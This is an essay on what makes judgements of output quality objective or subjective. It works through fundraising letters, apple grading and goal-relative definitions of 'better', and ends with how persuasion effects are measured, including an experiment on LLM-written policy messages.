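# Objective and Subjective Standards for Judging the Quality of Outputs

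## What objective and subjective mean when quality is judged

Most people divide judgements about the quality of essays, designs, plans, arguments and answers into objective ones, which are matters of fact, and subjective ones, which are matters of opinion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Objectivity* ties both words to a perceiver (the subject) and a thing that exists whether or not anyone perceives it (the object). Everyday use is looser. People call a judgement subjective when there is no right answer, but also when the answer is hard to get, when judges disagree, or when nobody has said what "good" means. Looking for a right answer is pointless only in the first case.

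Take a charity that has two fundraising letters, A and B, and must choose between them. Five people speak up for A:

- It has under 300 words.
- It will bring in more gifts than B from this mailing list within 30 days.
- Experienced fundraisers would rate it more persuasive.
- It is better written.
- I prefer it.

Each letter is an *output*, meaning the thing being judged, whether a person or a machine made it. The *evaluator* is the person or machine that judges it. The *standard* is what the evaluator measures the output against when calling it good or better. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle (1995) observes that nobody talks of better and worse stones until someone has put a stone to use, such as a weapon or a paperweight. Letters are hard to judge because they already have several uses.

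### Four questions in one

Someone who asks of these claims "isn't that subjective?" may be asking which standard the speaker has in mind. Or the question may be whether, given that standard, there is an answer that does not depend on the evaluator. It may be whether anyone can find the answer, or it may only be whether people agree on it. The five claims give different results:

| Said of A | Standard | Answer independent of the evaluator? | Can anyone find it? | Do people agree? |
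|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 300 words | A length limit | Yes | Yes, by counting | Yes, once they count |
| More gifts than B in 30 days | A stated goal | Yes | Only by mailing both letters | Perhaps, and perhaps wrongly |
| Fundraisers would rate it more persuasive | Fundraisers' ratings | Yes | Yes, with a survey | The fundraisers may split; the survey still has a result |
| Better written | Unstated | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Often not |
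| I prefer it | The speaker's liking | No | The speaker can, at once | They have no need to |

Someone who says that A is "better written" than B hasn't said what standard they are using. One colleague may agree because A has no grammatical mistakes, while another disagrees because A's sentences are lifeless. Both can be right, since they are judging different things. Much of what passes for subjectivity in offices is probably this kind of disagreement, which goes away when people say what they meant.

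The letters do not determine which standard the charity ought to use. It might care most about gifts, or about its reputation for decent prose. Searle's account of functions offers a reply to the objection that, because people choose the standard, every verdict resting on it is a matter of opinion. He argues that the function of the heart is to pump blood only because people value survival. If they thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the noisier heart would be the better heart. But whichever of these values someone holds, they still have to examine the hearts to learn which is better.

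Once a standard is in place, we can test whether a claim depends on the evaluator by keeping the letters, the mailing list and the 30 days the same and replacing the person making the claim with someone who has opposite tastes. The word count and the number of gifts stay the same. So do the experienced fundraisers' ratings of the letters, except for one vote if the speaker is one of them. But "I prefer it" may well become false. From here on, an *objective evaluation* is one whose truth, once someone has fixed the standard, does not depend on the evaluator's own opinion or liking. A *subjective evaluation* is one whose correctness, if it has any, depends on the evaluator's own response or preference.

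A question can have a factual answer that nobody can check yet. Anyone can check the length of A today, but nobody can check the gifts. To do that, the charity could post A to a random half of the list and B to the other half, wait 30 days and count. Until then everyone is guessing, but about a matter of fact. Boyne (1983), in *Objectivity and moral judgements*, quotes a simple example from E. R. Emmet's introductory book *Learning to Philosophize*. Two observers disagree over which of two similar-looking sticks is longer, and a scientist with instruments has to decide. Emmet says it is a matter of fact which stick is longer, "though the facts may be difficult to discover". He contrasts this with someone who tries two chairs and calls one more comfortable, and who would probably admit, if pressed, that he means he finds it so.

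If the charity posts A to the whole list and throws B away, nobody will ever know how much B would have raised. Miller (1998), in *Anti-realist views of objectivity*, discusses claims that people understand but could not settle even in principle. He treats this as one way in which claims in mathematics or cosmology might be *more* objective than claims about comedy, since there is little temptation to think that a joke could be funny in a way nobody could detect. On that view, an answer nobody can reach counts, if anything, in favour of objectivity. With "I prefer it", by contrast, the speaker knows the answer immediately. Boyne adds a small qualification, which is that people can be mistaken about what their tastes are, though the tastes themselves cannot be mistaken. A loyal friend of A's author might sincerely believe that he prefers A and discover on rereading that he prefers B.

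Agreement is separate from all of this, as a real case similar to the charity's two letters shows. For *No Substitute for the Real Thing*, Goswami and Urminsky (2020) worked with a small arts organisation in Chicago that had a supporter willing to match donations. One version of its appeal, the plain letter, promised that the supporter would give a dollar for every dollar the reader gave. Another, the credit letter, promised that the supporter would add a dollar to the reader's contribution, which let readers take credit for the whole sum. Goswami and Urminsky showed these and other versions to 105 fundraising managers with an average of ten years' experience. 70% expected the credit letter to draw more donors than the plain one, and 14% expected it to draw fewer. The organisation then posted the versions at random to past donors. 8.1% of those who were sent the plain letter gave, compared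 with 4.1% of those who were sent the credit letter.

That mailing was small for the number of comparisons in it, so Goswami and Urminsky registered their analysis in advance and repeated the central comparison in 2018, with 3,036 past donors. The plain letter won again, by 4.1% to 1.9%. Most of the managers had agreed on the wrong answer to an objective question, at least for this organisation's donors. How firmly managers agree also depends on how they are asked. In a further survey, 200 managers each began by rating just one of the two letters, and the ratings showed no reliable difference. They rated the credit letter higher when they could compare the two, as anyone choosing between A and B does. Fundraisers can rate a letter as more persuasive even when it will bring in fewer gifts.

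Another example comes from *Do Thank-You Calls Increase Charitable Giving?*, in the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, which reports experiments on thanking new donors by phone, a standard fundraising practice. Fundraising professionals predicted that the calls would raise donor retention by 80 percent. The researchers randomly assigned 500,000 new donors to receive a call or not, and found a precisely estimated effect of zero.

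Disagreement is not a good test of whether a question is subjective either. Boyne points out that people disagree about matters of fact, and describe accidents they have witnessed badly, without anyone concluding that there was no fact to get right. The narrator of Wilson's *Metaethics from a First Person Standpoint* (2016) similarly notes that many people believe wet feet bring on a cold, which doesn't make the question a matter of opinion. Both Boyne and Wilson are writing about morality, where it is much less clear what would settle a dispute, but the same reasoning applies to judging letters. Agreement may still have some value as evidence.

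### What exists only in minds, and what is a matter of opinion

Persuasion can be judged objectively even though giving starts in the donor's head, because "objective" and "subjective" have more than one meaning. Searle holds that they have several senses, of which two matter here. In the *ontological* sense, which concerns what exists and how, the words describe things. A pain is subjective because it exists only if somebody feels it, while a mountain is objective because it would exist with nobody around. In the *epistemic* sense, which concerns knowledge, the words describe judgements. "Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during the year 1632" is objective, while "Rembrandt is a better artist than Rubens" is subjective because its truth depends on the attitudes, feelings and points of view of the people who make and hear the judgement.

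A statement can be subjective in one sense and objective in the other. Calling Mount Everest more beautiful than Mount Whitney expresses an opinion, though the mountains exist outside any mind. A pain exists only in a mind, but if someone who says "I now have a pain in my lower back" does have one, the statement is a fact whatever anyone else thinks. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, applies the distinction to money. A piece of paper is a twenty dollar bill only because people collectively accept it as one, but anyone who believes it isn't one is mistaken.

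The claim about gifts has the same structure as the claim about back pain. A donor's sympathy exists only in the donor's mind, but the number of donors who felt enough of it to send money is a fact, and an evaluator can get it wrong. Likewise, each fundraiser's rating is an opinion, but whether most fundraisers share it is a matter of fact. "I prefer it" can be read in two ways. As a report about the speaker, it is like the claim about back pain, and a colleague could record as a fact that she prefers A. It is subjective as an evaluation *of the letter*, because the only standard is the speaker's own liking.

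When someone judges an output, the question is whether the answer depends on the *evaluator's* mind. A definition can easily obscure this. Raibley, in *Objectivity/Subjectivity of Values*, calls evaluative facts (such as the wrongness of stealing) objective if they hold independently of the beliefs and attitudes of subjects, and subjective if they depend on them. If this definition were applied to fundraising letters and "subjects" included donors, a letter's success in raising money would be subjective, however carefully the charity had counted the donations. Searle's wording is closer to a test of the evaluator's mind, since the attitudes he mentions belong to the people who make and hear the judgement, not to those who merely open the letter.

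Searle also says that the epistemic contrast between objective and subjective is a matter of degree, which seems right for judgments about letters. "A is clearer than B" is probably less objective than a claim about word count and more objective than a statement of liking. How objective it is depends on how much the speaker has said about what counts as clear, and for which readers.

### Measurable, impartial, agreed

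People also call a judgement objective because someone measured something, because the judge was fair, or because everyone concurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Objectivity* has separate sections on faithfulness to facts, on the absence of value commitments, on freedom from personal bias, and on objectivity as a feature of scientific communities. It is not hard to see why one word covers so much. Two people step outside, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and one finds the weather chilly and the other pleasant; with working thermometers both would report 20°C. Measuring takes the observer's peculiarities out of the result, and an impartial judge tries to do the same by effort. Agreement is then what one would expect to see if the effort had worked. There are countless ways of being wrong, so two people who are both wrong will usually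 give different wrong answers, and a shared answer is some evidence of truth. (The fundraising managers show how this can fail. Those in the further survey expected the credit letter to give donors a warmer feeling about their gift, and people who reason alike can be wrong alike.)

A judgment can be precise or impartial and still depend on the evaluator. A panel can give letter A 7.3 out of 10 for charm, but the score still reflects the panel's taste. A competition judge can read both letters without knowing who wrote them, favour neither writer, and still decide entirely by personal liking. Conversely, a biased evaluator can state an objective truth, as the vain author of letter A does if he correctly says that it has 280 words.

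Calling something "objective" also praises it. Douglas (2013), in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, finds that all uses of the word carry the force of "I endorse this and you should too". Gelman and Hennig (2015), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, think "objective" and "subjective" are unhelpful enough that statisticians should replace them wherever possible. They would replace objectivity with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and subjectivity with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They complain that researchers anxious to look objective hide the choices they had to make, or leave out relevant information that they have.

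This is good advice about how to describe the conduct of an inquiry, but it helps less with the letters. An evaluator can be open, fair-minded and in agreement with every colleague and still be wrong about the gifts. Of the items on Gelman and Hennig's list, only correspondence to observable reality bears directly on whether there was a fact to get wrong. So there is a case for reserving "objective" for the epistemic sense, without implying praise, and for saying "measurable", "impartial" or "agreed" when that is the intended meaning.

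If "objective" is not used as praise, "subjective" should not be used as criticism either. Boyne objects that Emmet's scheme allows only two sorts of judgement, those that a test can verify and those that rest on personal preference, and that expert judgement fits neither. People trust an expert's evaluation, even where no test would confirm it, because the expert can tell what is relevant and how much it matters. Boyne imagines a man who condemns whatever a person does if that person has very long fingernails. We can see that this is a bad reason without measuring anything. An editor who calls A better written because it reaches its request in the second sentence gives a better kind of reason, one that a colleague could weigh and dispute. It is harder to say whether such reasons can make the verdict objective or only make it a well-considered preference.

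## Judging an output against a stated goal

An editor might say letter A is better written because it makes its request in the second sentence. Her colleagues may not know what would show that this is a bad reason. It helps if she states the goal of the early request, for example that more people on this mailing list will read as far as the request and that more will therefore give. Her reason is then a claim about cause and effect that could be wrong.

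### Objective verdicts without objective values

Someone can accept that claims about whether an output meets a stated goal are true or false and still think that no values are objective, as the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie did. He opened *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by stating that there are no objective values, meaning that the world contains no requirements that apply to people regardless of what they want. Most commentators have taken him to hold that all moral claims are untrue. Berker (2019) argues in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that Mackie denied only that moral values are objective, and thought that people create them.

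Mackie held that people commonly evaluate things against standards they have agreed on or assumed. If the standards are determinate enough, he wrote, how well something meets them is "an objective matter, a matter of truth and falsehood" (quoted in Finlay, 2008, *The Error in the Error Theory*). He applied this even to justice. According to Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, Mackie considered it a clear case of injustice for a court to convict someone it knows to be innocent, because the finding conflicts with what the law and the facts together require. An observer can see that conflict without judging whether the law is good.

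Mackie took "good" to mean, roughly, satisfying the requirements in question, but Finlay points out that Mackie often shifts from standards to ends or purposes. The difference matters for outputs because anyone can check a letter against a length limit by looking at it, but checking it against a purpose requires finding out what effect it has.

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright examined how we judge things relative to a purpose in the Gifford Lectures that became *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963). His main example, in the chapter *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, is a man carving meat who says that one knife is better than another because it is sharper. This judgement depends on a causal link between a sharp edge and a smooth cut, which may not hold for some materials, and a logical link between a smooth cut and a better knife, which exists only because this man wants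 smooth slices. For someone cutting the pages of a book, sharpness is no particular virtue. Von Wright calls the wish for smooth slices the "subjective setting of the purpose". Once the purpose is set, the man is judging that one knife cuts more smoothly than the other, and he may be mistaken.

The judgement is just as objective if the man has no idea why one knife cuts better. It is also objective if he says a knife is better *for him* because its small handle suits his small hands. Someone with bigger hands might do better with the other knife, but which knife suits which hands is still a matter of fact. Von Wright calls the judgement subjective only when the man prefers a knife regardless of how it cuts, perhaps because it belonged to his grandfather, and adds that the man is then no longer judging how well the knife serves its purpose.

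It can be hard to tell whether a person is judging an output against its goal or reporting a liking. A knife with a pleasant feel may help its owner cut more smoothly, or he may just enjoy holding it. A fundraiser who says that letter A "just feels right" might simply like it, or she might have noticed something that will affect donors but that she can't name. Asking her whether she would change her mind if A raised less money would help to distinguish the two.

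### Apples that meet the grade

Von Wright's two links correspond to two ways of setting a standard. A *criterion standard* lists features that an output must have. Under a *goal-relative standard*, an output is good to the extent that it brings about a stated goal in stated conditions. For a knife, sharpness could be a listed feature, and cutting smooth slices could be the goal.

The American government grades apples mostly by criteria. Under the eCFR's *United States Standards for Grades of Apples* (2002), a federal regulation, a Red Delicious apple must have a good shade of red over 66 percent of its surface to be U.S. Extra Fancy, 40 percent to be U.S. Fancy and 25 percent to be U.S. No. 1. For a McIntosh, the figures are 50, 33 and 25 percent. Varieties outside a list of twelve have no colour requirement. A hail dent more than a sixteenth of an inch deep disqualifies an apple from Extra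 Fancy, and one more than an eighth of an inch deep also disqualifies it from Fancy. Up to 10 percent of the apples in a lot may fall short of the grade, as long as no more than 5 percent are seriously damaged and no more than 1 percent have decay or internal breakdown.

Some of this grading depends on the inspector's judgment. An apple of a paler red can pass if it has enough extra colour to look as good as one that meets the minimum, and a "fairly well formed" apple may be slightly abnormal in shape as long as this does not detract materially from its appearance. Two inspectors could disagree about such apples. The Department of Agriculture sells colour plates that illustrate the minimum shade, which leaves less room for disagreement about colour.

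Suppose a school buys apples with the goal that pupils will eat them. The grades take some account of eating. They exclude overripe apples, which have very mealy flesh, and count defects that detract from edible quality. But pupils can still find a very red apple bland. Decay that develops in storage or transit also affects an apple's "condition" and not its grade, so a batch could go bad on the way to the school without losing its grade. Conversely, pupils might eat every apple in a batch of Red Delicious that misses all three grades requiring colour because only a fifth of each apple's skin is red.

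"This lot of apples is Extra Fancy" and "the pupils won't eat this lot" can both be true, and both are objective. The grade supports the conclusion that the pupils will eat the apples only if the listed features are causally linked to that goal, and the link may be weak or may no longer hold by the time the apples reach the school. Von Wright calls a feature such as sharpness a "good-making property" when it has a link of this kind, and he thinks we have to be content with rough generalisations about such properties. Sharper knives, for example, are better for most materials and most uses. Similarly, a brilliant record at medical school suggests that someone is a good doctor but doesn't prove it, because we need doctors to cure the sick.

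Many rules for writing seem to be criteria that somebody once thought would help the writing achieve its goal. For a fundraising letter, these might include "make the request early" and "keep it under 300 words." A charity has good reason to use such rules, since it can check them before posting anything and the writer knows in advance what to aim for, though a letter that follows them all may still raise no money.

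### A definition of better

To compare outputs by what they achieve, we need to say exactly what "better" means. Stephen Finlay, whose paper quotes Mackie above, has a theory of the word "good" that comes close to providing this. He holds that things are good only relative to some end, which speakers often leave unstated because the context makes it obvious. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of *Confusion of Tongues*, his 2014 book, glosses "good" as having properties that make a thing more likely to contribute to the ends that matter in the conversation. For outputs, this suggests the following definition:

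> Output A is better than output B for goal G in conditions C if and only if G is more likely to be achieved when someone uses A in those conditions than when they use B.

In symbols, A is better than B when P(G | A, C) > P(G | B, C). Many goals, like raising money, can be met to different degrees. For those, the better output is the one with the higher expected amount, which is the average of the possible amounts, each weighted by its probability. If Y is the sum raised, A is better than B when E[Y | A, C] > E[Y | B, C].

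The two versions of the definition can favour different outputs. Suppose one fundraising plan is certain to raise £3,000, while another has a one in four chance of raising £16,000 and otherwise raises nothing. The first plan is better if the goal is to pay a £2,500 bill, because the second will probably raise nothing. The second is better if the goal is the highest expected sum, because it raises £4,000 on average. People arguing over these plans may agree on every fact about them but have different goals.

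The conditions include who receives the output, when, and what else happens to them. If a charity sends A to its regular donors and B to people who last gave ten years ago, A may bring in more money without being the better letter. A verdict can also change when the conditions do. In his next chapter, *Utilitarian and Medical Goodness*, von Wright describes a man who wants to become a good runner and wonders whether smoking will hinder him. It may hinder him but not another man with the same goal and a different constitution. Von Wright says we could call the judgement "subjective" for that reason, but it would still be true or false. Similarly, A might be better for one mailing list and B for another.

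The definition measures how probable the goal is given the output. It is easy to reverse this by mistake and measure how probable the output is given the goal. Imagine that 90 charities post letter A and 30 of them reach their target, while 10 similar charities post letter B and 8 of them reach it. Someone who studies only the successful charities will find that 30 out of 38 used A, and may decide to copy it. But A succeeded only a third of the time, while B succeeded four times out of five. The two directions always give the same ranking if charities were equally likely to choose either letter in the first place, but otherwise the rankings may differ. As Chrisman explains in his review of *Confusion of Tongues*, Finlay analyses "ought" by starting from the goal. On that analysis, "in order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" means that, if Max does evade arrest, he is more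 likely to have mingled than to have done anything else relevant. When choosing between outputs, it is safer to start from the outputs.

Chrisman also worries about the word "probable". Finlay needs it to cover both objective chances and subjective likelihoods, and Chrisman doubts that subjective likelihoods belong in a scientific picture of the world. If "more probable" meant "more probable in the evaluator's opinion", then an evaluator who felt sure that A would succeed would be right to call it better, and the evaluation would be subjective after all. So the definition must refer to a probability that the evaluator can be wrong about. It works best where there are many similar cases. With a mailing list, for example, the probability that a reader gives in response to A can be the share of people on the list who would give if they received it. It is less clear what the probability is for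 a plan that one company will carry out once, in circumstances that will never recur. We could name a body of evidence and ask how probable success is given that evidence, but competent people may still disagree about the number.

The goal also has to be something other than the output itself. Chrisman imagines someone who says that Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake. On Finlay's account, the end is then that Max counts blades of grass, and it is of course very probable that he counts them if he counts them. A writer could likewise defend any letter by saying that the goal was to post exactly that letter, and the verdict would be true but uninformative.

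None of this depends on Finlay's more ambitious claim that moral uses of these words work in the same way and that we can explain them in non-moral terms. Chrisman doubts this claim, and Laskowski, in *How to Pull a Metaphysical Rabbit out of an End-Relational Semantic Hat*, argues that Finlay's account of "good" would need further assumptions that opponents could resist. Someone who agrees with them can still use the definition to choose between letters.

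### The argument, premise by premise

With the definition in place, the case for treating these comparisons as objective is short:

1. Someone has fixed the goal, the way of measuring it and the conditions.
2. What each output would bring about in those conditions does not depend on the evaluator's opinion.
3. Which output is better for the goal depends only on what each would bring about.
4. So which output is better for the goal does not depend on the evaluator's opinion.

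The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3. Premise 1 is needed for "better for the goal" to have a single meaning. Each premise is open to objections.

The charity's trustees could have chosen a goal other than gifts within 30 days, and nothing about the letters determined their choice. Mackie would agree, even if every trustee and donor had wanted the same thing. In a section of his book that appears online as *Extract 8* (2017), he says that agreement about what to value would give only shared values, and that "intersubjectivity is not objectivity". But premise 1 requires only that someone has settled on a goal. They then still have to find out which thing meets it better, as with Searle's noisy hearts.

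People who are free to choose a goal can choose it after the results are in. If A raised more money and B lost fewer subscribers, the writer of A will want to talk about money and the writer of B about subscribers, and both may say only true things. The charity can stop people from picking a goal to suit the result by naming its goal before it posts the letters, much as Goswami and Urminsky registered their analysis in advance, though the goal it names may still be a bad one.

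**Goals are vague.** Few people say "gifts within 30 days from this list" unless somebody makes them. They say they want a successful letter. Von Wright discusses the same problem with knives, since one person may call a cut smooth and a more demanding person may call it rough. He replies that the goodness of the knife is then exactly as vague as the smoothness of the cut, and that calling the judgement subjective for that reason would be more misleading than illuminating. He also observes that comparisons are often not vague. Two people who disagree about whether a cut is smooth can still agree on which of two cuts is smoother. This helps the charity, which only has to decide whether letter A is more successful than letter B.

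A comparison between two outputs can be vague when the goal has more than one natural measure. Suppose the goal is to "win support", and output A brings in £3,000 from 60 donors while output B brings in £2,600 from 90. There is no answer to which won more support until somebody says whether they meant money or donors. If A had won more of both, it would be better on either reading, and the vagueness wouldn't matter. You can find out whether a vague goal gives a definite verdict by trying each thing it might mean. When the verdicts conflict, somebody has to choose a meaning. That choice can leave out something important, since people who wanted "support" may have cared about goodwill, which neither count measures.

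The evaluator's opinion can affect the result. A fundraiser who believes in letter A may make more enthusiastic follow-up calls, which may bring in gifts. This is consistent with premise 2, because her belief helps cause the gifts but doesn't make her verdict correct. She could believe in A, make excellent calls and still raise less than B would have raised with the same calls. The charity should treat the calls as part of the conditions and keep them the same for both letters. If nobody has said who will make the calls or how keen the callers will be, premise 1 is not yet satisfied, and "which letter is better?" may have more than one answer.

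No reader gets both letters. If a donor, Mrs Shah, receives letter A, nobody will see what she would have done on receiving letter B. Half of the comparison is therefore hypothetical, and one might wonder whether there is any fact about what she would have done.

We often rely on facts about what would have happened. Someone who thinks that new brakes prevented an accident believes the car would have crashed with the old ones, and that belief can be reasonable even though nobody can repeat the drive to check. The definition also requires only the *probability* that a reader like Mrs Shah would give, so it can apply even if nothing settled in advance exactly what she would have done. The charity can estimate how well each letter would do across the whole list by posting each one to a random half.

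The charity can't learn from this test how the letters compare for each reader. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people on the list, 60 would give if they received A and 40 would give if they received B. Perhaps 40 people would give whichever letter they received, and another 20 would give only if they received A. Or perhaps 60 people would give only if they received A, and 40 different people would give only if they received B. The random halves would show response rates of about 6 percent and 4 percent in both cases. But in the first case the charity loses nothing by sending A to everyone, while in the second it would do much better if it could work out which readers to send B. The charity can therefore test whether A is better for the list as a whole, but it may never be able to confirm that A is better for Mrs Shah, even though that claim may be just as objective.

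### Weighing several goals

Premise 3 looks weakest when people want more than one thing. Suppose letter A raises £3,000 but annoys 60 subscribers into leaving the mailing list, while letter B raises £2,600 and loses 20. Von Wright notes that English speakers tend to call a tool "poor" when it does its job badly and "bad" when it does something else we don't want. A hammer that drives nails very efficiently but damages the wood is bad but not poor. In this sense, A is less poor than B because it raises more money, but perhaps worse because it loses more subscribers.

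Let v be what a subscriber is worth to the charity, in pounds. A is then worth 3,000 − 60v and B is worth 2,600 − 20v. A comes out ahead if

3,000 − 60v > 2,600 − 20v,

which simplifies to 400 > 40v, or v < 10. In other words, A brings in £400 more and loses 40 more subscribers, so it wins only if a subscriber is worth less than £10. At £5 each, A is worth £2,700 and B £2,500. At £15 each, A is worth £2,100 and B £2,300.

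The statement "A is better if a subscriber is worth less than £10, and B is better if a subscriber is worth more" is objective because it follows from the results and arithmetic. Two trustees should accept it even if they disagree about everything else. It may also be enough to decide between the letters, since a trustee who values a subscriber at £2 and one who says £8 can both vote for A without settling their difference. If one letter had raised more money and lost fewer subscribers, they would not have needed to put a price on subscribers at all.

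Sometimes the price put on a subscriber is a matter of fact. If the trustees care about subscribers only because subscribers give money later, they can try to find out how much. A subscriber who would have given £6 a year for another three years is worth £18, which makes B better. In that case the trustees have only one goal, to raise money over a period longer than 30 days.

But the trustees may care about subscribers for other reasons, such as thinking it wrong to pester people or wanting the charity to have many friends, even poor ones. Then they cannot work out what a subscriber is worth from the results of the mailing. Evers, in *The End-Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Weight of Reasons*, raises a related problem for Finlay. What someone ought to do seems to match the balance of reasons for and against it. Evers tries to define the weight of a reason in terms of probabilities, as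 Finlay's theory suggests, and finds that the result cannot explain this match. Whatever the right theory of reasons is, the charity faces a simple version of the problem, because it can know exactly what each letter does for each goal and still not know how much each goal should count.

Instead of setting a price, the trustees could decide that no letter may lose more than 50 subscribers, which rules out A however much money it raises. This is also a choice about goals, and once they have made it, the verdict is again a matter of fact.

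So premise 3 holds for each goal separately, and for several goals together once someone has said how to combine them. Until then, we can say only that A is better for one goal and B for another. Von Wright accepts this. A carving knife that is good for mutton but not for pork is good in one respect and not in another, and we can leave it there unless we have to choose a knife. He denies that choosing a worse knife because it is cheaper means preferring the worse to the better. We need money for other things too, so the cheaper knife is the better choice for our purposes taken together, although it is the worse knife. Trustees who choose B can likewise admit that A raises more money.

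### Whether the goal is worth having

Von Wright says that the value of an end is "totally irrelevant" to judgements about what serves it, which are purely causal. A confidence trickster who invents a charity can test two letters on a mailing list, just as a real charity can, and learn which takes more money from pensioners. His verdict would be as objective as the charity's. Chrisman gives a starker example: "Poison ought to be used in order to murder quietly." This may well be true, and someone horrified by murder can accept it.

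For the same reason, such a verdict doesn't give everyone a reason to act on it. Finlay thinks values have authority only over people who care about the relevant end. If a subscriber thinks the charity already has too much money, she has no reason to hope it sends A just because A would raise more. Speakers can hide this by leaving the goal out. Finlay's example, as Chrisman reports it, is telling Max that he ought to turn himself in when he plainly wants to evade arrest. The speaker doesn't mention that the end is doing what is morally right, and this puts pressure on Max to adopt it. Saying "A is simply the better letter" in a meeting can put the same pressure on colleagues. If gifts are all that has gone up, colleagues who care about something else are entitled to ask what A is better for.

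Some goals contain a value judgement that is easy to overlook. A doctor, for example, may want a leaflet that will benefit patients. Von Wright holds that a judgement about what is beneficial combines a causal judgement about a thing's effects with a non-causal judgement about how those effects relate to the person's good. An experiment can show that a leaflet leads patients to live three months longer and to worry more, but not whether they are better off.

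We can often judge a goal by asking what it is for. A charity's trustees may want gifts within 30 days so that it can pay its bills, and want it to pay its bills so that it can keep running a shelter. Whether each step leads to the next is a factual question, and the answer may persuade the trustees to change the goal. But we cannot judge a goal this way if they want it for its own sake, such as nobody having to sleep in the cold. Mackie thinks that nothing beyond people's own concern validates such a goal. He acknowledges that Plato, Kant and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought otherwise, and that Sidgwick believed reason prescribes happiness as an end. If Sidgwick was right, there is a fact about which goals are worth having, but the charity would not discover it by measuring responses to its letters.

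## When the goal is to change minds

Those responses can at least show the charity whether its letters persuade anyone. But a letter's persuasiveness consists entirely of what readers think, feel and do when they read it. Back pain also exists only in a mind, and there are still facts about it. Unlike a pain, though, which belongs to one person, a letter's persuasiveness depends on many readers, who differ from one another.

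### Properties that consist in a response

Philosophers call a property *response-dependent* if having it consists in how some group of minds responds. John Locke expressed a similar idea in the seventeenth century when he described colours and tastes as powers in objects to produce sensations in us. Mark Johnston introduced the modern term in 1989, and Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, gives the usual example that a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions.

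The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* gives a general form for such claims, with blanks for who responds, how they respond and in what circumstances. Most ways of filling in the blanks are absurd, such as the article's example of a theory on which the wrong actions are those that would make J. Edgar Hoover snicker just after he woke up. For letter A, the people could be those on the charity's mailing list, the response could be a gift within 30 days, and the circumstances could be receiving the letter by post in November with no follow-up call. Whether A is persuasive then depends on how the people on the list respond, and the evaluator's own response counts only if she is one of them.

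According to Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, philosophers introduced the notion partly to make sense of the thought that there is a fact of the matter about whether something is red, even though redness depends on us. He also describes a possible game in which the judge does have the last word, because a team scores a goal if and only if the referee calls one. Even a bribed referee who calls a goal she doesn't believe in changes the score. A head of fundraising with that sort of authority over persuasiveness could never be mistaken about it. But heads of fundraising don't have that authority, and most of the managers Goswami and Urminsky surveyed were mistaken about which letter would draw more donors.

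Hindriks also points out that a thing is popular only if many people in some group like it, whereas a thing can be red even if nobody has ever seen it. "Persuasive" seems closer to "red". Letter B could be the more persuasive one for this list even if nobody ever sends it, because persuasiveness depends on how people would respond.

The circumstances can't be defined as "whatever it takes to get the right result". The Stanford article uses circles as an example. A shape is circular if and only if perfect detectors of circles would believe it is, but this would be true whether or not circularity depended on minds. Suppose A does poorly in a mailing, and A's author insists that it persuades everyone who reads it *properly*. The charity can test his claim if he can say what proper reading involves, such as reading to the end. But if he only means "in such a way as to be persuaded", no result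 could count against him, so he hasn't said anything about the letter.

We can also ask which explains the other, the property or people's response to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* introduces this question with Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love an action if and only if it is pious, but Socrates thinks the gods love it because it is pious, while Euthyphro thinks it is pious because the gods love it. Euthyphro's order of explanation is right for persuasiveness, since a letter is persuasive because it moves its readers. Socrates' order looks better for the soundness of an argument, since a careful reader accepts the argument because it is sound, and it would be just as sound if she never finished reading it.

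This means that "A raised more money because it was more persuasive" explains very little. Johnston had a similar worry about colour. We want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red, but this is hard to defend as a causal explanation if being red just is being disposed to look red. Someone who wants to know why A raised more has to look at other features of the letter, such as its early request.

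### Measuring how far an output moves people

A usable definition of persuasiveness needs an audience, an outcome measure and a time. The persuasiveness of output A is then the average outcome if that audience receives A, minus the average outcome if the same audience receives something neutral or nothing at all:

persuasiveness of A = E[Y | A, C] − E[Y | control, C]

Y is the outcome at the stated time, and the conditions C include the audience. This difference is a *treatment effect*. It applies the earlier definition of "better for a goal" to goals of changing what people think or do. The charity can rank A against B without a control group by subtracting one letter's average from the other's. But some past donors would give even if they received no letter, so a charity that tests only A against B can learn which letter is better but not whether either raised enough extra money to cover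 its postage.

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) provides a clear example of how to estimate such an effect. The experiments took place in late 2022 and used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are early large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text. In the first experiment, about 1,200 Americans rated their support for a public smoking ban from 0 to 100, read a randomly assigned text, and then rated their support again. Some read a message for the ban by an LLM, some a message by an ordinary member of the public, and some an LLM message that another participant had chosen from a set of five. The control group read about an irrelevant subject, such as the history of skiing.

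With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance. The control group shows how much the answers would have changed without the message, perhaps because people answer differently the second time. If the control group's average rose from 50 to 51 and the message group's from 50 to 55, the effect would be 4 points, not 5. Bai and colleagues also used the first set of ratings to adjust for chance differences between the groups.

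The LLM messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points more than the control text, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 5.3. About 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way will contain the true effect. Messages by members of the public raised support by 3.4 points. In a second experiment, on banning assault weapons, the LLM messages raised support by 1.8 points and the public's by 2.4. In both experiments, the difference between the LLM and the public was small enough to be chance. One kind of message may well have been better than the other for these audiences, but experiments with a few thousand people were too small to determine which.

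Asking people for their opinion before showing them a message may change how they respond to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related puzzle in which a red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room and turns green when you switch on the light to check its colour. Someone who has just rated her support for a ban might read the message more defensively than if she had come across it in a newspaper. The comparison with the control group is still fair, because that group answered the same question, but it measures the effect only on people who have just been questioned.

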